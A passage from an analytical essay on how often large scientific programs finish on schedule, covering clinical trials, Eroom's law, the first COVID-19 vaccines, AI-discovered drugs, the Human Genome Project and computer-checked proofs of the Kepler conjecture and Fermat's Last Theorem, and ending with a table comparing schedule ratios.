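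These figures imply a median schedule ratio of a little over 1.3 for the trials that finished. Including stopped and unfinished trials raises the median to between 1.7 and 2.4. Even that range understates the delays, because many sponsors closed their trials without enough patients. Only 14.6 percent of trials finished on time with full enrollment. Sponsors were also slow to stop failing trials, and the typical stopped trial had already passed its planned completion date with 7 percent of its target enrollment.

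Only about 37 percent of these trials tested a drug alone, and recruiting patients for surgical trials is unusually hard. Applied Clinical Trials' *Are Phase III Clinical Trials Really Consistently Behind Schedule?* (2016) found a much better record among 1,787 company-sponsored phase III trials. Two thirds finished within 10 percent of the first estimate, and nearly 80 percent within 25 percent. To keep the baseline reliable, the analysis excluded any trial whose sponsor had entered its estimate more than 21 days after enrolling the first patient. It also found that estimates improved with a company's experience in the same area of medicine, up to about 30 trials.

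But their sample included only trials that began in 2008 or later and ended by 2013, so it favored quick finishers, as averages of recent programs do. Brøgger-Mikkelsen, Zibert and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in key recruitment performance metrics from 2008–2019*, found that company-sponsored phase III trials completed in 2012–2015 took a median of 24 months, and a quarter took more than 40. The 2013 cutoff must therefore have excluded a substantial share of the trials that started later in the period. Experienced companies probably finish on time more often than surgical researchers, though by less than the two samples suggest.

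Enrollment is the part of a trial that most often runs slow, and it has been getting slower. Brøgger-Mikkelsen and colleagues found that the median recruitment period rose from 13 months in trials completed in 2008–2011 to 18 months in 2016–2019, though only 606 trials had usable dates. By the later period, companies used more hospitals per trial, but each hospital enrolled fewer patients. Trials have also become more elaborate. *Two Decades of Rising Protocol Complexity* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that the median number of outcomes a trial sets out to measure rose from three in 2004 to seven in 2025. Countable tasks like enrolling patients ought to speed up with practice, but sponsors keep requiring more of each patient and narrowing who may take part.

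### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on drug research had halved about every nine years since 1950, as Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* recounts. They called the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law spelled backward. Over 60 years, the number fell about a hundredfold, the figure Scannell gives in a later essay for the OECD.

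The overall results of drug research worsened even though laboratory methods became much faster and cheaper over the same years. By the 2012 paper's estimates, new techniques raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold, and the cost of testing a molecule against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s.

In *Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov*, a set of notes on the paper, Yao (2021) lists three of its main explanations: new drugs must improve on a growing stock of good existing ones, regulators have become stricter, and companies switched to screening huge numbers of molecules against single proteins while understanding the diseases poorly. Another explanation in the paper is a habit of adding money and staff.

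Filipova and colleagues collected 60 estimates from 25 publications and found that 89.7 percent of drug candidates entering trials failed in the 1960s, 79.5 percent in the 1980s and 90.8 percent in the 2010s. The success rate therefore about doubled between the 1960s and the 1980s, then fell by about half, ending close to where it started. Eroom's law implies that approvals per dollar fell about 32-fold between 1965 and 2010, so nearly all of that fall must have come from spending more on each candidate. The early failure rates are rough because they come from small company surveys, but no plausible error in them would account for a factor of 32.

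Stricter regulation fits this pattern. Since 1962, US law has required companies to prove that a drug works, which takes large trials. The regulator rejects few applications, but its standards determine how much companies spend before they apply. Regulation cannot be the whole cause, since the decline was already under way in the 1950s. Competition from older drugs also raises costs, because showing a small improvement takes more patients than showing a large one. But competition explains little about diseases such as Alzheimer's, where existing drugs are weak and new ones still fail.

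The screening explanation accounts for the puzzle of better tools and worse results. Suppose a company tests many molecules and keeps the one with the best score, and that the scores have a correlation ρ with how well the molecules work in people. Under standard statistical assumptions, the expected quality of the chosen molecule is

expected quality = ρ × expected best score among N molecules

Quality and scores are both measured in standard deviations above the average molecule. The expected best score is 2.5 with 100 molecules and 3.9 with 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in testing raises the expected quality of the chosen molecule by only about half. If the faster test also models human disease less accurately, so that ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.33, the whole gain disappears. Scannell has since concentrated on this problem, and the National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell,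 CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp* describes the predictive value of disease models as perhaps the main bottleneck in drug research. Filipova and colleagues attribute 77 percent of failures to biological causes such as weak effects or harm to patients, which is consistent with poor models. Several of these researchers work for organizations that promote alternatives to animal testing, and the figure does not show that those alternatives would predict better.

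The decline in new drugs approved per dollar of R&D stopped around 2010. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* reports that the FDA approved an average of 25 new drugs a year in 2000–2010, 34 in 2011–2017 and about 50 in 2018–2024. The FDA approved 46 in 2025. Because approvals doubled, Eroom's law would have continued only if inflation-adjusted spending had risen about sevenfold in 16 years, and it rose far less. The number of approvals somewhat overstates the recovery, because about half of recent approvals are for rare diseases. Success rates in trials kept falling during the same years, so companies won more approvals mainly by testing more candidates.

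### The first COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. On December 11 the FDA authorized a vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech for emergency use, nine days after the United Kingdom did so. The previous fastest vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years to develop.

In early March 2020, Anthony Fauci, who directed the US government's infectious disease institute, predicted a vaccine in a year to a year and a half. Emergency authorization came after just over nine months, a schedule ratio between 0.5 and 0.8. Full approval came in August 2021, nearly 18 months after the prediction and just inside its range. The vaccine was therefore early only if the goal was to begin protecting people, rather than to get the full approval that other drugs need. US officials had aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end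 of December 2020 but reached about 3 million.

**Prior research** removed most of the discovery stage. Biologists had studied two related coronaviruses for years, and by 2017 they knew how to hold the spike protein in the shape that provokes the best immune response. Other researchers had learned in 2005 how to alter messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein, so that the body would tolerate it. Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose in March 2020, about two months after the virus's genome was published. Discovery and animal tests usually take years, but measuring the vaccine's development from January 2020 leaves out this earlier work, much as NASA's baselines leave out early planning.

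**Overlapping stages** saved more time. Companies normally wait for the results of one trial before planning the next. Pfizer and BioNTech instead combined phases II and III in a trial that began in July 2020 and needed less than five months. For drugs against the nerve disease ALS, *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* assumes in its financial model that a combined trial takes 37 months, less than half the typical 6.7 years for the two phases in sequence.

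Manufacturing before approval shortened the wait after authorization but did not make authorization come sooner. Companies produced doses while the trials were still running, so Americans received the first ones three days after the FDA's decision.

Public money made both kinds of overlap affordable. Companies run stages in sequence to avoid paying for a phase III trial or a factory when the drug may fail in phase II. The US government paid for Moderna's trials and agreed in July 2020 to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion if the vaccine succeeded, while Germany supported BioNTech. The US program also backed six vaccines at once. *Data-Driven Vaccine Clinical Trial Design Features and Associated Progress Patterns* found that 35.8 percent of 1,618 vaccine trials from 2012 to 2022 led to the next stage. At that rate, the chance that at least one of six independent candidates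 passes a given stage is 93 percent. The true chance was lower because all six vaccines targeted the spike protein, so their outcomes were not independent.

**Frequent infections** allowed the COVID-19 vaccine trials to end quickly. A vaccine trial must wait until enough participants fall ill to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. Pfizer and BioNTech planned their final analysis at 164 cases, and by mid-November 2020 they had counted 170 among about 44,000 participants, with 162 of the cases in the placebo group. If infections had been a quarter as common, the same trial would have needed about four times as much follow-up. The Zika epidemic, by contrast, faded before developers could test whether their vaccines worked. By November 2020, however, more COVID-19 infections would have saved little time, because the FDA also wanted a median of two months of safety data after the last dose.

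The causes worked together, so nobody can say how many months each one saved. Without a well-understood target, for example, governments would have had less reason to pay for factories in advance. The new messenger RNA method was not essential to the speed. On December 30, 2020, less than three weeks after the FDA's first authorization, China gave conditional approval to a vaccine from the state company Sinopharm that used killed virus, a technique from the early 20th century. This suggests that money, overlap and infection rates were the larger causes of the early finish. The same approach would do less for most other drugs. For example, a trial for a slowly progressing disease has to wait for patients to get worse, however much money its sponsor has.

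### AI-designed drugs

AI has probably shortened drug discovery at some companies. Insilico Medicine, a well-known AI drug developer, reports that it takes 12 to 18 months to get from the start of a project to a molecule ready for formal safety tests, compared with its estimate of two and a half to four years for traditional methods. The company chose the comparison and counts only projects that produced a molecule. A saving of about two years would shorten a 13-year process by around 15 percent. This is the kind of limit that Amdahl's law describes, in which the time taken by the other stages limits the overall gain from speeding up one.

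Insilico's leading drug, rentosertib, treats a disease that scars the lungs. In a 2025 report on 71 patients, those who took the highest dose gained lung capacity over 12 weeks while the placebo group lost a little. *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* (Pacheco, 2026) reported in September that the drug had entered phase III. If the trial succeeds, approval would come between about 2028 and 2031, assuming one to four years for that phase and up to a year for review.

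As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. People disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Bilodeau (2026) noted in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that others have failed, including an ALS drug from Verge Genomics that did not get past an early trial.

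AI has had a clearer effect on success rates than on speed. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reported that 75 percent of AI-assisted programs at small companies passed phase I in the latest three-year period, well above the rate for similar programs without AI. In phase II the two groups did equally well, and too few programs had reached phase III to compare. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports a similar pattern for an earlier group of 75 AI-discovered molecules. Nearly 90 percent passed phase I and about 40 percent passed phase II, the latter close to the historical average. Critics argue that developers mostly used AI on well-understood targets, where safety problems are less likely anyway. If AI raised phase I success from 47.3 to 75 percent for all drugs and changed nothing else, the overall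 chance of approval would rise from 6.7 to 10.6 percent. The same number of attempts would then produce more approved drugs, but each would take about as long as before.

Clinical development slowed in 2025. Its median length fell from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024 and then rose to 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), and median enrollment time rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months between 2024 and 2025. The ten-year figure can reflect little of AI's effect so far, because drugs that finish now began their trials long before current AI tools existed. Enrollment times respond sooner, but they also depend on which diseases companies study. Cancer trials enroll slowly, and they made up a larger share of all trials in 2025, though they enrolled somewhat faster that year. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical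 trial growth* (2026) attributes the longer median largely to that shift. AI may therefore be speeding up some trials without visibly changing the industry's median, though Roland, whose employer sells such tools, found no effect on overall speed either.

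## Genome sequencing and computer-checked mathematics

The amount of work needed to read a genome is known in advance, unlike the amount needed to find a drug. The same is mostly true of translating a known proof into a form that a computer can check, because the proof lays out the main steps. Each field has a well-known project that finished early: the Human Genome Project in 2003 and the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026.

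### What the 1990 genome plan assumed

The Human Genome Project set out to read the roughly 3 billion chemical letters, called bases, of human DNA. Its American sponsors, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE), budgeted about $200 million a year for about 15 years in *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), with the first five-year period starting in October 1990. The money also had to pay for chromosome maps, the genomes of several simpler organisms, and research on ethics.

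The sequencing methods of 1990 were too slow and too expensive for the project. In the most advanced laboratories, one person with one machine produced about 2,000 bases of finished sequence a day. At that rate, one person would have needed about 6,000 years to sequence the human genome. Each base cost $2 to $5, so the whole genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion, or two to five times the project's budget. Even if the sponsors had spent the whole yearly budget on sequencing, they would have needed 30 to 75 years.

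The 15-year plan therefore already assumed a much better method. NIH and DOE wrote that the cost would have to fall well below 50 cents a base before they would consider sequencing even one whole human chromosome. At 50 cents, sequencing the genome would use half the budget. They aimed to reach 50 cents by September 1995, which meant cutting costs by a factor of 4 to 10 in about five and a half years. In the completion-time formula, r had to be between 0.26 and 0.43, several times the rate of a typical technology.

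The sponsors doubted that improving the existing machines would be enough, so they also encouraged alternatives. One was capillary electrophoresis, which sorts pieces of DNA in thin tubes instead of flat slabs of gel. The machines that sped up the project nine years later used this technique. The original plan had named it among several possibilities, although nobody could have known in 1990 which of them would work.

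### Eight slow years

The project met some of its early goals ahead of time and others about three years late.

| Goal | Planned date | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic map, based on how often markers are inherited together | September 1995 | September 1994 |
| Physical map, with a marker about every 100,000 bases | September 1995, moved in 1993 to September 1998 | October 1998 |
| Sequencing at 50 cents a base | September 1995 | By October 1998 |
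| Working draft of the genome | End of 2001 | June 2000 |
| Finished sequence | End of 2005, moved in 1998 to the end of 2003 | April 2003 |

The sponsors revised the plan after three years. Collins and Galas, in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, reported that mapping had benefited from improvements no one could have anticipated in 1990. They thought that laboratories might bring the cost of sequencing down to 50 cents a base by 1996, but that sequencing would still be too slow to cover the whole genome. Francis Collins, who led the project at NIH, told BioWorld that sequencing had to become 100 times faster to meet the 2005 deadline, and that a lack of money was now the obstacle. Over the first three years the project had received $472 million, about 10 percent less than its planners had said it needed.

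The 1993 plan called for enough capacity to sequence 50 million bases a year by September 1998. At that speed, sequencing the human genome would have taken 60 years, but Collins and Galas were counting on capacity to keep growing exponentially.

By October 1998, laboratories had finished sequencing 291 million bases, compared with the revised target of 80 million, and could sequence about 90 million a year. Only 180 million of the finished bases were human, so the project had completed 6 percent of the human genome after eight of its 15 years. At the average pace to date, the whole genome would have taken more than 130 years.

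In the same month, the project's leaders moved the finishing date forward by two years. At 1998 capacity, the remaining 2.8 billion bases would have taken 31 years. According to the completion-time formula, capacity had to grow at r = 0.34 to finish at the end of 2005 and at r = 0.56 to finish at the end of 2003. It reached 1.4 billion bases a year by November 2002, a growth rate of 0.67. That rate implies a finish in about May 2003, and the project announced completion in April. The close match is partly luck, because capacity grew in jumps and laboratories used some of it on other species. Still, the calculation shows how a program with 94 percent of its sequencing left could be ahead of schedule.

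Costs followed the same pattern. They fell more slowly than planned until 1998, at a rate between 0.16 and 0.27, so the technology would have looked disappointing in 1995. They then fell at a rate of 0.42 until late 2002, when a finished base cost less than 9 cents.

### From draft to finished sequence

Sequencing machines can read only short stretches of DNA, so laboratories break the DNA into overlapping fragments, read each one, and use software to join them where they match. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* (Taylor, Eizenga and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a jigsaw puzzle. Repetitive DNA is like a stretch of blue sky, because its pieces fit equally well in many places.

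In February 1999 the project's leaders met in Houston, with less than 15 percent of the genome sequenced. Collins proposed producing a rough version of nearly all of it by the spring of 2000, 18 months ahead of schedule. According to Collins, Morgan and Patrinos in *The Human Genome Project*, attempts to raise output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed, and this proposal required a tenfold increase within months. The new capillary machines had only just gone into production and performed poorly for the first few months. But by January 2000 the project's 20 laboratories were together reading 1,000 bases a second. At that rate they could read the length of the genome once every 35 days, although assembling it requires many overlapping readings.

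The laboratories announced the draft on June 26, 2000. It covered 90 percent of the gene-containing part of the genome and had about 150,000 gaps. The scale-up had taken 16 months since Houston, and turning the draft into a finished sequence took another 34. Specialists had to close gaps, resolve contradictions between readings, and justify each of about 27,000 joins between pieces. This finishing work became the bottleneck once machines could read DNA quickly. A shortage of sequencing machines probably didn't cause the delay, since the same international network also produced drafts of the mouse and rat genomes during those months.

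NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) announced the end of the project on April 14, 2003. NHGRI, part of NIH, ran the American effort with the Department of Energy. The sequence covered 99 percent of the gene-containing regions, with at most one error in 10,000 bases and fewer than 400 gaps. The project cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, compared with the $3 billion Congress had been told to expect.

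The project beat its official schedule, but the size of the gain depends on the start date and the plan used. It took 12.5 years from October 1990 instead of 15, a schedule ratio of 0.83. The ratio is about 0.86 against the 1998 plan. But Congress had been paying for genome research since fiscal 1988, and the sponsors described the years up to 1990 as a time for getting organized. Collins and colleagues say that the National Research Council called for a 15-year project in 1988. The project finished almost exactly on time if counted from that recommendation. NIH and DOE described the same recommendation as a plan to sequence human DNA over two decades, which would make the ratio about 0.75.

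### What "complete" left out

The Human Genome Project's 1990 goals included determining "the complete sequence of human DNA." Its 2003 sequence left out about 8 percent of the genome. Most of the missing DNA was in long repetitive regions, including the centromeres, the pinched parts of chromosomes that help divide them between cells.

*The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998) reports that several of the project's advisers worried that, without a detailed definition of "finished," the project could simply declare the genome complete when 2003 arrived. The 1998 plan therefore applied only to DNA that laboratories could reliably copy and sequence with the technology of the day. This definition was narrower than the 1990 wording, but the sponsors published it five years before they claimed success. They also exceeded their coverage target of 95 percent of the gene-containing regions.

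Filling in the rest took another 19 years. The project had copied human DNA in bacteria, piece by piece, which worked badly for repetitive regions, and more work with this method brought little progress. Machines that read much longer stretches solved the problem. Some produced accurate readings of about 20,000 bases, and others produced less accurate readings of more than 100,000. A long enough reading spans a whole repetitive region, so the software can now determine where the pieces belong.

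Researchers formed a consortium in 2019 to complete the human genome sequence with these machines. *Telomere-to-telomere assembly of a complete human X chromosome* described the first human chromosome sequenced from end to end. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) covered every chromosome except Y, and the Y chromosome followed a year later. If the 1990 goal was to sequence every base, the schedule ratio is about 2.2. Even in the 2022 sequence, the order of some repeated genes on three chromosomes was modeled, because the longest readings were still too short to determine it.

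The missing part turned out to contain few genes, as NHGRI had expected in 2003. Nurk and colleagues predicted 99 new protein-coding genes in it, about 0.5 percent of the total. For a biologist looking for disease genes, the project had nearly finished in 2003, so the ratio of 0.83 is the more useful figure. For a forecaster, the last 8 percent shows the risk of measuring progress by counting units of work. The remaining bases counted the same as the others toward the total of 3 billion, but the method that had read the rest could not read them.

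End-to-end sequencing is still not routine. *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* describes a later effort that sequenced 65 people's genomes with long reads and completed 39 percent of the chromosomes.

### Technology, rivalry, money and the definition of the goal

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and the equipment maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, later called Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome by itself. The public project set its 2003 date four months later, and many people in the private sector saw this as a response. Collins admitted that the announcement had a "crystallizing effect" but said the project would have kept its new date if Celera had dropped out. The timing partly supports him, because a paper he published in 1995 indicated that the project was already two years ahead of schedule before Celera existed.

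Rivalry probably did more to speed up the draft. Collins and colleagues list Celera among the reasons for the push in 1999, because they feared that scientists would have to pay a private company to see the genome. The final date remained 2003. The finished sequence required a draft anyway, so the race changed the order and pace of the work without adding much to it.

Celera is also evidence that technology matters. It started later, with newer machines, and skipped the slow mapping stage by breaking up the whole genome at once and reassembling it in one large computation. In June 2000, about two years after its founding, it announced a draft jointly with the public project, which had begun a decade earlier. Celera did not do all ten years of work itself, because it could use the public project's data, which anyone could download within a day of its production.

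Extra American funding is a weak explanation for the early finish, since the project received less than planned in its first years and cost less than planned overall. But the $3 billion estimate was made for the US Congress, and by 1998 the planners expected foreign laboratories, mainly British ones funded by the Wellcome Trust, to produce about a third of the sequence. If the $2.7 billion cost covers only American spending, the total effort was larger than a comparison of the two figures suggests.

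Officials gave several reasons for moving the date. ORNL's *U.S. Human Genome Project 5-Year Research Goals 1998-2003* credited new technology, experience from pilot projects and the contributions of foreign partners. Collins and colleagues also credited good management, such as NIH's ending funding for laboratories that fell behind on output or cost. All these accounts come from people who ran or sponsored the project.

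The best explanation for finishing before 2005 is that capacity grew about twice as fast after 1998 as the deadline required. The definition of the goal affected the final ratio even more. Under the 1990 wording, the program would have finished 17 or 18 years late with the same technology, money and rivalry.

### What it means to formalize a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs for other mathematicians, who fill in routine steps and trust earlier papers. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) defines a formal proof as one in which every logical inference has been checked, back to the axioms of mathematics. To produce one, people or AI systems rewrite the argument in a precise language, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step and rejects any that does not follow.

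Ordinary checking can miss serious mistakes. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Bailey (2026) recounts in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* that the proof Andrew Wiles submitted in 1993 contained an error. Wiles repaired it with a former student, Richard Taylor, and in 1995 published a 129-page proof that took months to verify.

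A proof assistant confirms that a proof establishes its stated conclusion, but not that the conclusion means what mathematicians intended, so someone still has to check the definitions and the final theorem.

Progress in formalization can be counted, though less neatly than in sequencing. A team can track how many of the written proof's intermediate results it has finished. But one sentence in a paper may rest on well-known facts that nobody has written down in full, so the list of results grows as the work proceeds.

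### Twelve years for the Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal-sized balls is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998 with a long written argument and three major pieces of computer code. The proof did not appear in full until 2006. In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize the proof.

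After six years the project was still under way. Its members had substantially rewritten the text of the proof to make it easier to formalize, and had written theses on each of the three pieces of code. A conference in Hanoi in 2009 turned the project into a large international collaboration. Hales's 2012 book, cited in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), set out the argument as a blueprint for formalization. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), the official account of the completed project, was published 12 years after the announcement.

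Much of the work in a formalization can come before the final code. The Flyspeck team first had to reorganize the published proof and find ways for a proof assistant to check very large calculations.

In 2009 the team's ultimate aim was a complete formal proof in a single proof assistant, but it settled for a slightly different result, a proof that combined two assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. Anyone who relies on the proof must also trust that statements kept their meaning when translated from one system to the other.

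### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

About ten years after Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed formalizing the proof. The theorem was also on a list of 100 that the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk used to track progress in formalization, and it became the only one not yet formalized.

In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, began a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in the proof assistant Lean. A British research council gave him £1 million for five years of work. The grant did not require a complete proof. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, Buzzard explains that he promised to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s and leave those results for later. He also promised to add basic concepts of modern number theory to Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library,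 and to write an interactive document for exploring a modern version of the proof.

The AI company Anthropic announced a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) says that its model Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote the proof in 11 days, from August 7 to August 17. Dozens of copies of the model worked together and proved 29,511 theorems, about 2,700 a day. The code is more than 13 million lines long. Buzzard compiled it, used a separate program to confirm that it proved the intended statement, and found that it "checks out."

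The schedule result depends on whether one measures the proof or the project. A formal proof existed 20 to 32 months after Buzzard's project began, depending on the start date used within 2024, which is a third to a half of the planned five years. The proof also went well beyond what the grant required. But Buzzard's own project is still running, because a proof was only one of its planned results. The case resembles the search for the Higgs boson, in which a rival laboratory reached a goal of the canceled Texas collider.

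Claude followed a 1995 account of Wiles's original argument instead of continuing the work of Buzzard's team, which was formalizing a more modern proof. Having to start over matters little when the new method can do the whole job in 11 days and the old plan has about three years left.

### How much people had prepared

The 11-day count excludes a lot of earlier work, much as the nine-month count for the first COVID-19 vaccine excludes years of research on related viruses. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem and explained the proof in print. Volunteers and researchers had spent years building Mathlib, on which Claude's code depends. Claude's main argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above, and four mathematicians had earlier formalized a group of cases that includes all the smaller odd primes.

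People had also built Prove2Me, the platform that organized the work. Developed by a group at Columbia University, it breaks a large theorem into small tasks and records which results depend on which. According to the developers' description, DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), early attempts without the platform failed because the AI agents lost track of these dependencies and repeated one another's work. The platform also kept a plain-language description of each theorem, so an agent could find and reuse what another had proved.

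In November, Martin (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents running a newer model had reproduced the formal proof with general-purpose tools and a shared database. Anthropic already knew by then that the approach could work, which made a second attempt less risky, but the result still means that the specialized platform that had seemed essential in August was no longer necessary three months later.

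Cost is harder to compare. Anthropic reports that the first run produced about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models generate. Buzzard wondered whether the company had spent more than the £1 million that the five-year project received. If it had, the AI run would still have saved a lot of time, but it might not have saved money.

### Proofs that people can use

The finished proof is much harder to use than it was to produce. Anthropic says the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. On a machine with 96 processor cores, it takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as all of Mathlib. A person reading one line a second for eight hours every working day would need almost two years to read it.

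Many of the intermediate results are also narrower than those in the published literature. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) used pairs of AI agents to compare selected parts of the code with the original papers. Some theorems applied only to Frey curves, the special curves that would exist if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. That is enough to prove Fermat's theorem, but a mathematician who needs the general result would still have to formalize it. Asher found no mathematical error in either the code or the papers.

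Buzzard is therefore still adding number theory to Mathlib and preparing the document for human readers. So far, AI has sped up writing proofs far more than making them general, readable and fit for a shared library. That work isn't obviously beyond AI, and Anthropic's team did not set out to do it. But a 2024 forecast for "formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem" would now be years too late if it meant only a checked proof, and still unresolved if it also meant the library and guide.

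The genome project left a similar gap between the sequence and the treatments people hoped it would lead to. NIH and DOE had predicted that the sequence would eventually help treat many of more than 4,000 genetic diseases. Finding disease genes became much faster, and by 2003 biologists had identified over 1,400, up from fewer than 100 in 1990. But testing a treatment in patients did not become much faster, and the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research kept falling until about 2010.

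The finish date was easier to forecast in sequencing than in formalization. In 1998 the genome project's leaders had years of data on sequencing costs and capacity, and could work out how fast capacity had to grow to meet a given date. Formalization had no comparable trend that would have predicted 11 days. Buzzard, one of the best-informed people in the field, had planned for five years of work and a partial proof. Even at Anthropic, the result went further than Tianyi Peng expected. Peng, whose Columbia group builds tools for AI formalization, had only wanted to test whether Claude could make progress on the theorem.

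## Whether a better method predicts an early finish

The Human Genome Project and the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem both finished early after a better method became available. The scientists at Livermore also improved their methods, but they reached ignition ten years late. Three claims, from broadest to narrowest, might explain the difference. The first is that programs whose methods improve tend to finish early. The second is that improvement has this effect only when it exceeds what the plan assumed. The third adds that the goal must stay fixed and the remaining work must be divisible, so that many people or machines can do separate pieces at once.

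### Ten schedules from nine programs

The table lists the programs in order of schedule ratio. A dash means that no change of method after the baseline is known.

| Program | Kind of goal | Schedule ratio and baseline | Change of method | Did the plan expect it? | Work it sped up | Other causes of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Known quantity of work | 0.3 to 0.5, five-year plan of 2024 | AI agents wrote the proof | No | Nearly all of the proof, little of the library or guide | Existing library, a company's money, narrower result |
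| First COVID-19 vaccine | New result | 0.5 to 0.8, forecast of March 2020 | Messenger RNA, overlapping trials | Probably in part | Design, waits between trials | Public money, frequent infections, emergency standard |
| Human Genome Project | Known quantity of work | 0.83, 1990 plan | Capillary sequencing machines | In part | Reading DNA, but not closing gaps | Narrower definition, foreign money, rivalry |
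| Roman Space Telescope | Facility | 0.87, 2021 plan | — | — | — | Reserve, added money |
| Large Hadron Collider | Facility | 1.4, 1996 plan | — | — | — | Failed magnet connection |
| ITER | Facility | 1.7, 2010 plan, if it meets its 2039 date | Faster production of magnet wire | Probably | One component | Defects, pandemic, unrealistic plans |
| National Ignition Facility, building | Facility | 1.9, 1995 plan | — | — | — | Weak management and oversight |
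| Webb telescope | Facility | 2.8, 2010 plan | — | — | — | Technical problems late in the work |
| National Ignition Facility, ignition | New result | 3.2, 1995 plan | New targets, simulations and laser pulses | No | Search for a working target | Original target failed, laser opened late |
| Superconducting Super Collider | Facility | None, canceled | — | — | — | Estimated cost more than doubled |

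Ten schedules are too few to show any but a very strong pattern, and they weren't chosen at random. The genome project, the vaccine and the Fermat proof are famous partly because they were fast. Four of the ten finished early, whereas about nine in ten of the NASA missions in *How to Solve Big Problems* (2022) ran late. The table also omits the thousands of drug candidates that failed and so have no finish date.

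In the table, three of the five schedules with a change of method ended early, compared with one of the five without. If changing method made no difference, a split at least this favorable to new methods would still arise by chance about one time in four. Counting ITER as a change of method is also debatable, since its wire suppliers may have added capacity more than they changed their technique.

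The result depends even more on what counts as finishing. All three programs that finished early with a new method did so by the looser of two definitions: a genome without its repetitive regions, emergency authorization instead of full approval, and a checked proof without the promised library and guide. By the stricter definitions, no program in the table has yet finished early because of a better method.

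### Improvement by itself

Larger samples also count against the claim that improvement by itself leads to early finishes. *How to Solve Big Problems* compared NASA's missions with those of SpaceX, which reuses and keeps upgrading standard rockets and capsules instead of designing each mission from scratch. SpaceX's projects took an average of 49 months from the decision to build or the signing of the contract to the first successful launch, while NASA's took 82. Yet all 15 SpaceX projects with schedule data finished late, by an average of 40 percent, compared with 57 percent for 122 NASA missions. The median delays were closer, at 29 and 35 percent, and the difference in delays between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

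These averages imply that SpaceX typically promised a mission in about 35 months and NASA in about 52, so SpaceX's planners had already counted on most of their extra speed. *How to Solve Big Problems* attributes SpaceX's lateness mainly to the strategy of its founder, Elon Musk, who sets very early dates to motivate staff and attract customers. The comparison is rough because fifteen projects are too few to rule out a moderate difference in punctuality, and because NASA's missions included planetary probes, which are different from rockets.

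The economist Albert Hirschman gave a reason to expect better results. He thought that planners underestimate the difficulties ahead but also underestimate their own creativity, so they find solutions once they are in trouble (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015, *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*). He based this idea, which he called the Hiding Hand, on 11 projects. *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg, 2018) reports a test on 2,062 projects, in which unexpected benefits outweighed unexpected costs in only about a fifth.

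Lavagnon Ika, one of Flyvbjerg's critics, asked World Bank supervisors about 161 projects. In their answers, Hirschman's pattern was four times as common as the planning fallacy, the opposite of Flyvbjerg's result. But the supervisors rated projects from memory, and Ika counted four of the seven points on the rating scale as success. Flyvbjerg compared estimates with recorded outcomes, so his figures are better evidence, although they measure costs and benefits rather than time. People who collect stories of creative rescue can also easily stop watching too soon. One of Hirschman's favorite examples, a paper mill in Pakistan, looked like a success when he wrote about it but later failed badly.

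A better method is therefore a poor predictor of an early finish. Teams often get faster, but their planners tend to count on the extra speed when they set the schedule, or the work turns out to be so much harder than expected that the improvement doesn't make up for it.

### Improvement beyond the plan

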